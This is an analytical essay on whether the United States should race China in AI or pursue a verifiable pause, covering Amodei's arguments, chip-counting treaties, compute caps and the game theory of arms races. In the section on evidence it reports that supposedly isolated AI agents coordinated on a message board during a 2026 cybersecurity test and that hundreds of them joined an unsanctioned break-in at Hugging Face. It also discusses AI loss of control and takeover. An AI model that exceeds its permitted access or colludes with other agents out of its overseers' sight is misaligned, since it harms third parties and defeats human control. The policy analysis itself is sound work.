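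Mateusz replies with cases in which great superiority wasn't enough. The United States failed to get what it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The people of North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age technology and still drive off visitors. These examples don't settle much. America limited its spending on those wars and grew impatient with keeping soldiers abroad, which is the sort of constraint Amodei expects AI to remove. No government has a strong reason to conquer North Sentinel, as Mateusz partly acknowledges.

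Nuclear deterrence is a better reason for doubt. The weaker side can deter the stronger one without matching it, as long as the stronger side suspects that one submarine would survive an attack. An attacker would have to trust that its AI had found every submarine, with no way to test this beforehand. It also takes time to turn a lead in software into drones and factories, and the other side can be catching up in the meantime. Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen assumed a gap of three years, which is longer than the lead Anthropic hopes to secure.

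So a decisive advantage is possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely. Amodei's main argument for acting on the possibility is that being wrong would be terrible. If nobody can gain such an advantage, China is less frightening, but the entente is also less promising, because its adversaries would have much less reason to give up. Mateusz expects that such a race could end in something like the Cold War, with two heavily armed sides and neither able to win.

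A government doesn't need a lead over other countries to use AI to repress its own citizens, and Amodei writes that an AI-enabled totalitarian state may be the default outcome in China. He points out that several powers could each become impossible to overthrow at home even if none could conquer the others. An American lead does not prevent that, though denying China chips might delay it. After that, the democracies would have to use their superiority to change how China governs itself, which is much riskier than defending themselves.

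### What China is trying to do

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that by default the US and China would race to build AI as fast as they could. Several people who have looked into China's plans disagree that China would move that fast.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), divides the competition into computing power, models and applications. By his account, China knows it is far behind in chips and expects to need about ten years to catch up. Its strategy, which observers call "fast follow", is to accept models a year or two behind America's until then, while smuggling chips and copying American advances to keep the gap from growing. It hopes to win on applications by putting slightly worse AI into factories, robots, drones and missiles while America's better AI answers questions in data centers.

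Alexander infers from this that China's leaders don't really believe in superintelligence or in AI that rapidly improves itself. If they did, a lag of a year or two would terrify them. He names one exception, Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek. Alexander's account comes mostly from personal conversations, which makes it hard to check, though he says two other writers, Nathan Barnard and Dean Ball, reached similar conclusions.

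Mateusz similarly found in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party treated AI as one major priority among many and seemed most interested in particular uses. An American congressional commission had called for a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI first, but the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that it cited no evidence for its claims about the Chinese government's intentions. Triolo goes further, writing that the companies making China's most advanced models are all civilian, have few or no links to the military, and concentrate on civilian uses.

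In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips and is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. It also says the Chinese military is buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with cyberattacks. Anthropic isn't neutral, since it competes with the companies that make these models and accuses some of them of copying its own, but its claims about the military are specific.

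The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An army can use a model that a civilian company made, particularly if anyone can download it. And Anthropic, much like Alexander, describes Beijing's priorities as using AI across the economy and building it into robots. There is good evidence that China wants to be strong in AI, including military AI, and to stay near the front, but only weak evidence that its government is racing to build AI that would let it dominate the world.

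Alexander was writing before Claude Mythos Preview existed, and Chinese leaders who didn't believe in superintelligence in 2025 may have begun to. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who, after the model's release, likened China to a side still sharpening its swords against an opponent with a Gatling gun.

Amodei can accept most of this, because he mainly fears what the Chinese government could do. In January 2026 he explained that he singles out China because no other country combines such strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. A country that follows closely will eventually reach powerful AI, whatever its aim. Alexander also wants America to win and strongly supports export controls.

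But "fast follow" weakens the claim that China would keep going if the democracies stopped. A follower relies on the leader for ideas, models to copy and proof that a method works. If American companies slowed down, China would probably catch up for a while and then have to develop new methods itself, with fewer chips and leaders who might not see the point. China's pace today depends partly on America's, though it is hard to say how much China would slow down.

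### The suicide race

Tegmark thinks all of this misses the main danger. If the West pursues the entente, he argues, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety to win. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a "suicide race" because whichever side wins, the AI it built would take control from both.

The argument depends on Tegmark's openly stated assumption that people will work out how to build AGI before they work out how to control it. Only the order matters to him, not when AGI arrives. His MIT group has worked on AI safety since 2017, and he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will solve the problem in time if companies simply keep scaling. He complains that most work on alignment teaches a model what not to say without changing its goals, like training a committed Nazi never to mention his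 views. He expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, tools and other programs, and thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. He also challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan.

If Tegmark is right that developers would lose control of AI, it doesn't matter which country wins the race, and almost everything else in the case for staying ahead is irrelevant too. If he's wrong, and careful developers can keep control, a country can win the race. Tegmark acknowledges that Amodei and others who favor the entente agree with him that AI could take over, and differ only in predicting that they won't lose control of it. A commenter on his essay suggested that the disagreement also depends on whether people should worry more about losing control or about permanent authoritarian rule.

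Amodei feared something close to this in his April 2025 essay on interpretability. By January 2026 he thought there was a good chance that the work on steering AI would succeed in time. He knows the research well, but his hopeful judgment falls far short of the standard Tegmark would apply. Tegmark wants developers to prove quantitatively that AGI is safe before anyone may build it, as the makers of jet engines must do for their engines.

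Losing control of AI would probably be worse than an authoritarian victory, because it could kill everyone, whereas people living under a dictatorship might still find a way out. Amodei fears that AI would close off the usual ways out. Even so, the case for staying ahead depends mostly on which disaster is more likely, as a crude calculation shows. A future in which democracies build powerful AI and keep control of it, or in which nobody builds it, scores 100. Lasting authoritarian rule scores 20, and loss of control scores 0. The calculation assumes that America wins if it races, that China wins if America holds back and China builds the technology, and that the risk of losing control is the same for both countries.

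| Chance that the builder loses control | America races | America holds back, 80% chance China builds it | America holds back, 40% chance China builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 34 | 67 |
| 25% | 75 | 32 | 66 |
| 50% | 50 | 28 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 22 | 61 |

The model's scores are made up, and its assumptions skew the result in both directions. Assuming that America is certain to win favors racing, while treating a world without powerful AI as no worse than one with safe AI favors holding back. But the model shows that two people who put the risk at 10% and 90% can both reason well and reach opposite conclusions. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25%, and racing comes out ahead in the model throughout that range.

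The table also shows that people who agree about alignment can still disagree about racing. If China is 80% likely to build powerful AI anyway, racing is the better choice until the risk of losing control reaches about 76%. If that likelihood is only 40%, the threshold drops to about 35%. So Amodei and Tegmark disagree partly about the risk of losing control and partly about whether China would build powerful AI anyway.

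Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories are less careful than American ones, so the risk may not be the same for both countries. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety tests as of 2025. American government testers found that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If Chinese laboratories are also less careful about keeping control of their systems, even somebody who worries only about losing control has a reason to want America ahead. But a model that helps criminals would not necessarily escape its makers, so the tests are weak evidence about the danger Tegmark has in mind. And if he is right that nobody can control such a system yet, being more careful than DeepSeek would not prevent that danger.

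Tegmark proposes instead that both countries go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, systems that people can control and use for particular purposes, but hold back AGI until somebody can show that it is safe. He expects each government to adopt such rules out of self-interest, as governments have done with drugs and aircraft, and then press other countries to do the same. He thinks the wait would be worth it even if it lasted a couple of decades.

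This would deal with loss of control better than the entente does, but much of Amodei's other fear would remain. The cameras, face recognition and phone monitoring that China has used against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang are all tool AI, and so are many of the drones armies are now building. A dictator who never built AGI could still use such tools to strengthen his control at home. Conquering the rest of the world with them would be much harder if other countries had tools of their own and no government was secretly building something more powerful.

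## Whether a pause is possible

Tegmark's plan depends on the US and China both holding back the most capable AI, for decades if necessary, while each suspects the other of cheating. Amodei doesn't believe they could. But in calling a pause "infeasible" he rejects several proposals at once, and his reasons are much stronger against some than against others.

### Who would have to stop

Any one company could pause immediately without anyone else's agreement, but Amodei objects that its competitors would soon build the same systems. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark made a similar point in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), writing that a pause by one laboratory would change which company was in the lead but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. In November Amodei gave another reason against pausing alone, arguing that a company has more influence over its rivals'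 safety practices when it leads. He admitted that leading also speeds up the field.

A short pause by one company does seem to achieve little. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model, with research continuing as usual, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think their model slightly understates the effect. A company that paused for a long time and stopped research as well would lose its lead. But its pause might do some good that Amodei leaves out. If a company among the best placed to see the danger stopped and explained why, governments would have a reason to take the danger seriously that an essay can't provide.

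A pause by every company in one country would require a law. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that a single law could bind OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI, and that each company would then know the others were following the same rules. But he objects to an American pause because American law can't bind Chinese companies.

Adding the other democracies would bring few more leading companies into a pause, because nearly all of those outside China are American. The allies matter more for hardware. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A coalition of democracies could therefore pause and cut China off from these chips at the same time. Amodei still objects that China would keep going, but his own plan has the democracies use part of their lead for caution. His objection therefore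 limits the length of a pause, which would have to be shorter than their lead.

Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead is much shorter than that. If he is right, a pause has to include China.

In the January essay, Amodei gives two reasons against a joint pause: AI is enormously valuable, and there is no "meaningful enforcement mechanism". These are separate problems. If Chinese leaders would rather win than see both sides stop, the agreement needs penalties as well as inspections, because inspectors can only report cheating. If both governments would rather stop together than race, as Tegmark thinks they should, the main obstacle is each side's fear that the other will cheat, which inspections can largely resolve.

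Inspection doesn't have to be perfect in either case. Suppose a government would gain G by cheating successfully and lose L if inspectors caught it, which they do with probability p. Cheating loses on average when p is greater than G/(G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, inspectors need to catch just over half of attempts. If success would bring lasting dominance worth nine times the loss, they need to catch more than 90%. So anyone who believes, as Amodei does, that powerful AI could be decisive will demand a great deal from an inspection system. It would also have to catch a cheater early enough for the other side to restart and catch up.

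### Counting chips and inspecting data centers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a detailed draft treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and three colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, the calculations a chip performs. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times that many. The coalition would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and people could keep using existing models.

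Members would first have to locate the chips. Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to sit in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. That is slow enough for inspectors to ignore a cluster of that size.

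About 320 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in three months. They would draw roughly half a megawatt, no more than a large office building, and nobody would spot them from a satellite. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 32,000 chips and some 45 megawatts over the same three months, which would be much harder to hide.

Because small clusters are easy to hide, inspectors would have to start counting chips at the factories. They would compare what each plant produced with what owners declared, and look for any chips unaccounted for. This is practical for new chips because only a few companies make advanced chips, the special memory they need and the machines that produce them. For the millions of chips already sold, inspectors would have to reconstruct the count from sales records, customs data and intelligence, and smugglers falsify records.

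The inspectors then have to check what the declared chips are doing without learning commercial or military secrets. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would rerun short stretches of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a cheater used 5% of a country's declared chips for a secret run, and nobody could fake the snapshots, a random check of 60 chips would expose it about 95% of the time. But inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about, so the method still depends on an accurate count.

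Mauricio Baker and colleagues found in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states could eventually verify compliance through six largely independent methods. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through programs that protect whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat several at once. But engineers have yet to build many of these devices or test them against a determined adversary. The field is also young. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an essay arguing that verification is possible, traces its beginning to the month before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

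*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) separates the verification techniques a country can use unilaterally from those that require an agreement. American intelligence agencies can already look for large data centers in China, but they would need China's agreement to station an engineer inside one.

Favaro and Clark write that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, that the inputs have ordinary uses, and that whoever quietly continued during a pause might take the lead. They cite the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces as evidence that countries can build systems to verify compliance, but they say such systems took decades of work on both infrastructure and trust, and they add, "We don't have that long."

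That treaty is a more encouraging precedent than they suggest. American and Soviet negotiators began talking in 1981, during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, and their leaders signed the treaty six years later. For 13 years, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Votkinsk and checked what left it, while their Soviet and then Russian counterparts did the same in Utah. A permanent team outside a chip factory could do a similar job. The treaty's end is less encouraging. The inspections stopped in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and withdrew in 2019.

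Amodei was right in January that nobody had a working mechanism for enforcing a pause, but he wrote as though that meant engineers and diplomats could not build one.

### If America can withhold chips, it may be able to count them

Amodei's own policy depends on chips being fairly easy to control. In a footnote to the January essay, he called export controls simple and wrote that they "appear to mostly just work". This fits awkwardly with the same essay's claim about enforcement. If American officials can track enough chips to keep millions of them out of China, they already know much of what a treaty inspector would need to know.

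The tools used to enforce chip export controls would also help enforce a pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass. One, on chip security, is meant to let officials verify where exported chips are. Inspectors monitoring a pause would want to verify this too. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei was less worried about Chinese companies renting chips in foreign data centers than about their owning chips, because the owner of a data center can cut off access instantly. If each side kept its largest clusters in a neutral country, a treaty could be enforced the same way.

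Still, withholding chips is easier than enforcing a treaty. The United States and its allies can decide what to sell without consulting China, whereas a treaty would require Chinese officials to admit foreigners to their data centers, including military ones, and to the factories that make Huawei's chips. American officials would have to admit Chinese inspectors in return. Export controls can also work even if some chips get through. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the controls weren't designed to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, whereas MIRI's limit would fail if a few hundred escaped it.

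A leak would probably do less damage during a pause than these numbers suggest. A government cheating with 32,000 hidden chips would have to use them for its experiments as well as its training run, and it would have no new American models to copy. Its advantage would grow slowly at first, which would give inspectors more time.

Export controls may also end the chip scarcity that makes a treaty practical. Amodei expects Chinese chipmakers to catch up in 10 to 15 years, and the more chips America withholds, the harder they have to try. Advanced chips are easiest to count while most of them come from a handful of factories outside China. China would also have the most reason to accept inspectors now, if they came with an offer of chips. In November Amodei wrote that the United States should pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which leaves no chips to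 offer.

Chips are the main input to advanced AI, and they are scarce enough that governments could track them. This weakens Amodei's claim that a pause is unenforceable, but it isn't evidence either way about whether China's leaders would agree to the tracking.

### Better methods need fewer chips

The evidence that most weakens the case for a treaty based on chips comes from Anthropic. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power to the growth in what models can do in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

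By the arithmetic above, 32,000 H100s could do that in three months. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of the same generation by early 2025, though some were weaker. At about $20,000 each, the price that figure implies, 32,000 chips would cost $640 million, less than the $1 billion of trade that Amodei thought smugglers could hide. So Kaplan's figure is a problem for export controls as well as for a treaty. Powerful AI may need much larger training runs than today's models, and running millions of copies certainly takes many chips, but nobody can now assume that a country needs millions of chips to train a leading model.

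A user of the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), drew the pessimistic conclusion within a day in *backslashN's Shortform*. The user pointed out that some plans for international agreements assume inspectors will be watching every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, and worried that clusters outside their view might already be large enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's figure covers most, not all, of the year's models, and that the most capable may well have used more.

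A fixed limit also weakens over time. If methods become three times more efficient every year, a run of 10²⁴ operations will match one of today's 10²⁶ runs in a little over four years, or in about two and a half if they become six times more efficient every year. To prevent this, MIRI's draft restricts research into better methods as well as large training runs. The research restriction is the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can come up with better methods without a data center.

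Researchers need computing power to find out whether an idea works. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and others have built on this to suggest a different kind of limit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Once he allows for those extra chips, AI's share falls below half. He uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labor, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments.

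In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose to limit C by capping the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable. Companies could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. They would disclose how they use their chips, and independent auditors would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company initially uses 64% of its computing power to improve capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay explosive, AI-driven progress by a year. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent AI from taking over, so they want governments to use it to arrange something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty.

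Under Greenblatt's formula, a cap that cut C from 64% to 15% of a company's computing power would roughly halve the rate of progress. But if better AI then made research labor ten times more plentiful, progress would be almost twice as fast as before the cap. Regulators would have to cut C to about 6% of its original level to cancel out the extra labor. A cap on research would hold up better than one on training runs, but regulators would have to keep tightening it.

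Some of what a pause would require already exists. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, Anthropic released a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power and said that outside evaluators would monitor such figures.

Kaplan was writing about a proposal that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made in November for avoiding the problem. Each company would promise not to let its models' pretraining loss go below a certain level until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Better methods would not weaken this limit, because it applies to the model and not to the number of chips used to train it.

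But loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so a company could hold its loss steady and still make its models far more capable in that stage. Kaplan likes loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, which a complete system would have to mitigate. Nobody can measure the loss of a model they don't know exists, so a treaty with China would still need inspectors to find the chips.

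### How much evidence would justify a pause

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said the case for AI being dangerous was suggestive enough to worry him, but nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers give up the technology or pause it. He said they would need compelling evidence of a threat to every country in the world, and he told people who wanted a pause that their "number one task should be to develop that evidence". He expected to learn a lot over the next year to year and a half about how dangerous the models were.

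Amodei would require critics to provide evidence of danger before anybody stops. Harlan Stewart of MIRI objects that Anthropic once put the burden of proof on developers instead. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company considered that advanced AI might be extremely hard, or even impossible, to make safe. It warned that signs of this might be sudden and hard to spot, and concluded that people should act as though they might be in such a world until they had sufficient evidence that they were not. By that rule, developers need evidence of safety before they carry on.

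In Amodei's defense, Anthropic was describing how careful people ought to behave, while he was predicting what would persuade governments. He could be right that Beijing would never pause without proof of danger, and his company could still have a duty to give the world some proof of safety.

But he was addressing people who want "us", including Anthropic, to pause, and he gave the job to people badly placed to do it. Outsiders can't study a model that a company hasn't released, and companies decide how much to publish about what happens inside them. In January he applied a similar standard to domestic law, writing that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger.

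Some of that evidence arrived in July 2026, 17 months after the interview. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In September Amodei wrote that the agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

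The incident helped convince Amodei that companies must slow down, but not that they should pause. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so it fell well short of the proof of danger to civilization that he had asked for in 2025. It was still the right kind of evidence, because researchers no longer have to argue from theory that large numbers of AI agents might cooperate in attacks nobody wanted.

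Amodei's standard of evidence has no clear threshold. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and a standard of evidence needs the same. Otherwise people can treat each new incident as worrying but not quite serious enough to justify stopping. Waiting for proof that would satisfy every government is also dangerous, because the first event to provide it might be a catastrophe.

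### What changed during 2026

In Anthropic's June report, Favaro and Clark went beyond what Amodei had written in January and described how much of its work the company had handed to Claude. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

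They also described an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. Claude agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

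The report based its call for an option to pause on these results. Favaro and Clark expected Anthropic to pause too if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way that everyone could verify, and said the company would help build the systems this required.

Critics quickly questioned Anthropic's motive. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the company of warning that AI could end humanity and then racing ahead anyway. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days earlier.

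The Fudan analysis also describes the report, not quite accurately, as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or pause. Favaro and Clark asked for the ability to pause, and said what Anthropic expected to do under conditions that nobody could yet meet. Marcus has a point that this statement requires nothing of the company today, but people can hold the company to it if the conditions are ever met.

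In June, the American government imposed a different kind of halt. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reported that the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. The order limited who could use the models, not how fast Anthropic could build new ones, but it showed how quickly the government can restrict a frontier model.

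In late July, 1,171 people, including Pachocki and Kaplan, appealed to the American government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an employees' letter about tools for a slowdown. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI also carried out its own partial pause after the Hugging Face break-in, but a pause by one company doesn't bind any other.

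In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and to pause advanced AI development. By November, the magazine *Reason* reported, Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Neither proposal would bind companies in China, so Amodei's objection to a national pause applies to both.

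By then much of the debate was about pacing. Leicht (2026) explains its appeal in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. A country that pauses has to restart later, possibly from a worse position, while one that paces can keep adjusting its speed to what its institutions can handle. He also complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, which lets supporters claim benefits that might never arrive.

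The American and Chinese governments had also begun to talk. In 2025, Amodei's understanding was that Chinese officials had shown little interest when an American delegation raised AI safety. An official dialogue on AI was then planned for September 2026. Ahead of it, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged both sides to discuss slowing down. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. During Xi Jinping's state visit that September, the White House announced steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not itself limit AI development, but Washington and Moscow also set one up in 1963, a few weeks before they agreed to their first ban on nuclear tests.

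Amodei welcomed the hotline in a footnote to his November essay. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry had attacked his September essay, which had asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling. That same week, Amodei told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) took the remark as evidence that he was agitating for an AI Cold War. Even so, Amodei now wants the American government to try to coordinate with China on safety, though not to negotiate a pause.

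## Whether calling a race inevitable helps to cause it

The Chinese commerce ministry's attack on the September essay shows that officials in Beijing pay some attention to what Amodei writes. His forecast that China will not stop could therefore affect whether it does stop. Critics think that predicting an AI race can help cause one, much as a rumor that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by leading customers to withdraw their money.

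Normalizing a race means making it seem expected, blameless or beyond anyone's choice. It is easy to confuse with describing, predicting or advocating a race, all of which Amodei has done. He described the competition in January 2025, when he wrote that DeepSeek had come close to the best American models. He predicted a race when he told ChinaTalk that the United States and China would by default build AI as fast as they could. He advocated one in the entente passage, where he wanted the democracies to scale quickly. Readers can check all of that against his words. But normalizing is an effect on readers, which a writer can have without wanting it, so the charge depends on what the essays led people to believe and do.

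### When beliefs decide the outcome

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back, and one of them scores the possible results like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both rival states would most like neither to race, but each does worst if it holds back while the other races.

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better only if p is more than 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 0.7 will hold back, since 2.8 beats 2.7. If somebody persuades it that the chance is only 0.6, it will race, since 2.6 beats 2.4, even though the rival has done nothing different. Once the rival notices, it has good reason to race too, so the government's pessimism helps to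 cause the race it feared.

If the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, a government should race whatever it believes about its rival. Racing beats holding back by 5 to 4 when the rival holds back, and by 2 to 0 when it doesn't. Talk that lowers p then has no effect, because both governments would race anyway. The accusation against Amodei therefore depends on which payoffs the United States and China face.

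Amodei's views suggest the game in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since he thinks powerful AI could give one country lasting dominance. In that game, his pessimism about China would not cause the race. But governments act on the payoffs they believe in, and his essays may change those beliefs too. If T is the payoff from racing while the rival holds back, and the other numbers stay as in the table, holding back is the better choice only when p, the chance that the rival holds back, is more than 2/(6 − T). Raising T from 3 to 3.5 raises this threshold from about 0.67 to 0.8. A government that thought its rival 70% likely to hold back would then switch to racing because somebody had persuaded it that racing alone was worth more.

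Warnings about the danger have the opposite effect. If fear of losing control cut the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1, holding back would be the better choice whenever p was above one half. Amodei's essays discuss both the prize and the danger at length, and we can't learn from the game which of them his readers remember.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) developed a fuller version in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, a leading state and a lagging one each decide whether to pause or race toward superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under some conditions, which they call Trust, both states prefer a joint pause, but each has to guess whether the other will keep to it. Under others, which they call Preemption, a race is the only stable outcome. Under still others, the leader pauses and the laggard takes the opportunity to race, which is what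 Amodei fears China would do.

Preemption is most common when the two states are nearly level, so the model gives some support to Amodei's view that parity is dangerous. But it also suggests that his forecasts could encourage a race. States are more inclined to race when they are confident that superintelligence can be built, and a pause makes sense under a wider range of conditions when they are unsure. Announcing that such systems are almost certainly coming by 2030 removes some of that doubt, even if the announcement is honest and correct.

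Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a stable pause now, but more is opening up as people take loss of control more seriously. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Amodei has probably contributed to the concern about loss of control.

### Defense that looks like attack

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. This can happen even if neither state is aggressive or mistaken about what the other is doing, as long as neither can prove that its intentions are peaceful and neither will risk its survival by trusting the other.

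Amodei means export controls to be defensive, but an official in Beijing sees a rival cutting off a technology that both sides consider vital. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a resulting snowball effect, in which harsher US measures to hold back Chinese AI lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait, and China's response gives Washington new reasons for alarm.

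Amodei doesn't discuss this problem in the January 2026 essay, although it is an obvious objection to his plan. His reasons for worrying about China are largely about how its government treats its own people. But a government can be brutal at home without endangering its neighbors, and other countries most need to know whether it would use AI against them. Amodei could point out that China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. That is a better reason for caution than autocracy alone, though it also shows how an AI race could turn into a war.

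The claim that AI could be decisive makes the dilemma worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race also imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would let the winner dominate everyone else, a country that is falling behind has an enormous incentive to stop the leader first, by sabotage or war.

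It matters, then, whether Chinese leaders believe the claim. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suspect that most policymakers still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. This makes governments careless about losing control of it, but it may also make them less likely to attack a rival's laboratories. An essay that convinced Chinese leaders that powerful AI was real and decisive would make them more careful about losing control of it, but might also make them more likely to attack.

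Rendall and colleagues don't think China is obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence now, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. They also note that Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a desperate race, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. If Chinese leaders judge America mainly by its actions, they are getting mixed signals, and the essays are only a small part of those signals.

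Sarah Kreps dissents in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), where she suggests that speed might reduce the risk of conflict. She sees much of the danger in the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when each side can misjudge the other. Getting through that period faster would leave less time for mistakes. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that rapid development is already leading companies to cut corners. Kreps's argument would make a race less worrying as a cause of war, but it doesn't lessen the concern about losing control of AGI once it is built.

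### Borrowed arguments

In early September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected some AI researchers' calls for a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. This is very close to Amodei's January argument that authoritarian states would keep going and that coming second would be a disaster. Bessent did not mention Amodei's other idea, that a country with a lead should give up some of it for safety.

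He could have learned the argument from someone other than Amodei. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said she wanted to win against China, and Sam Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the hearing as an example of how both parties talk about AI, and argues that this rhetoric has led the United States to give up rules at home.

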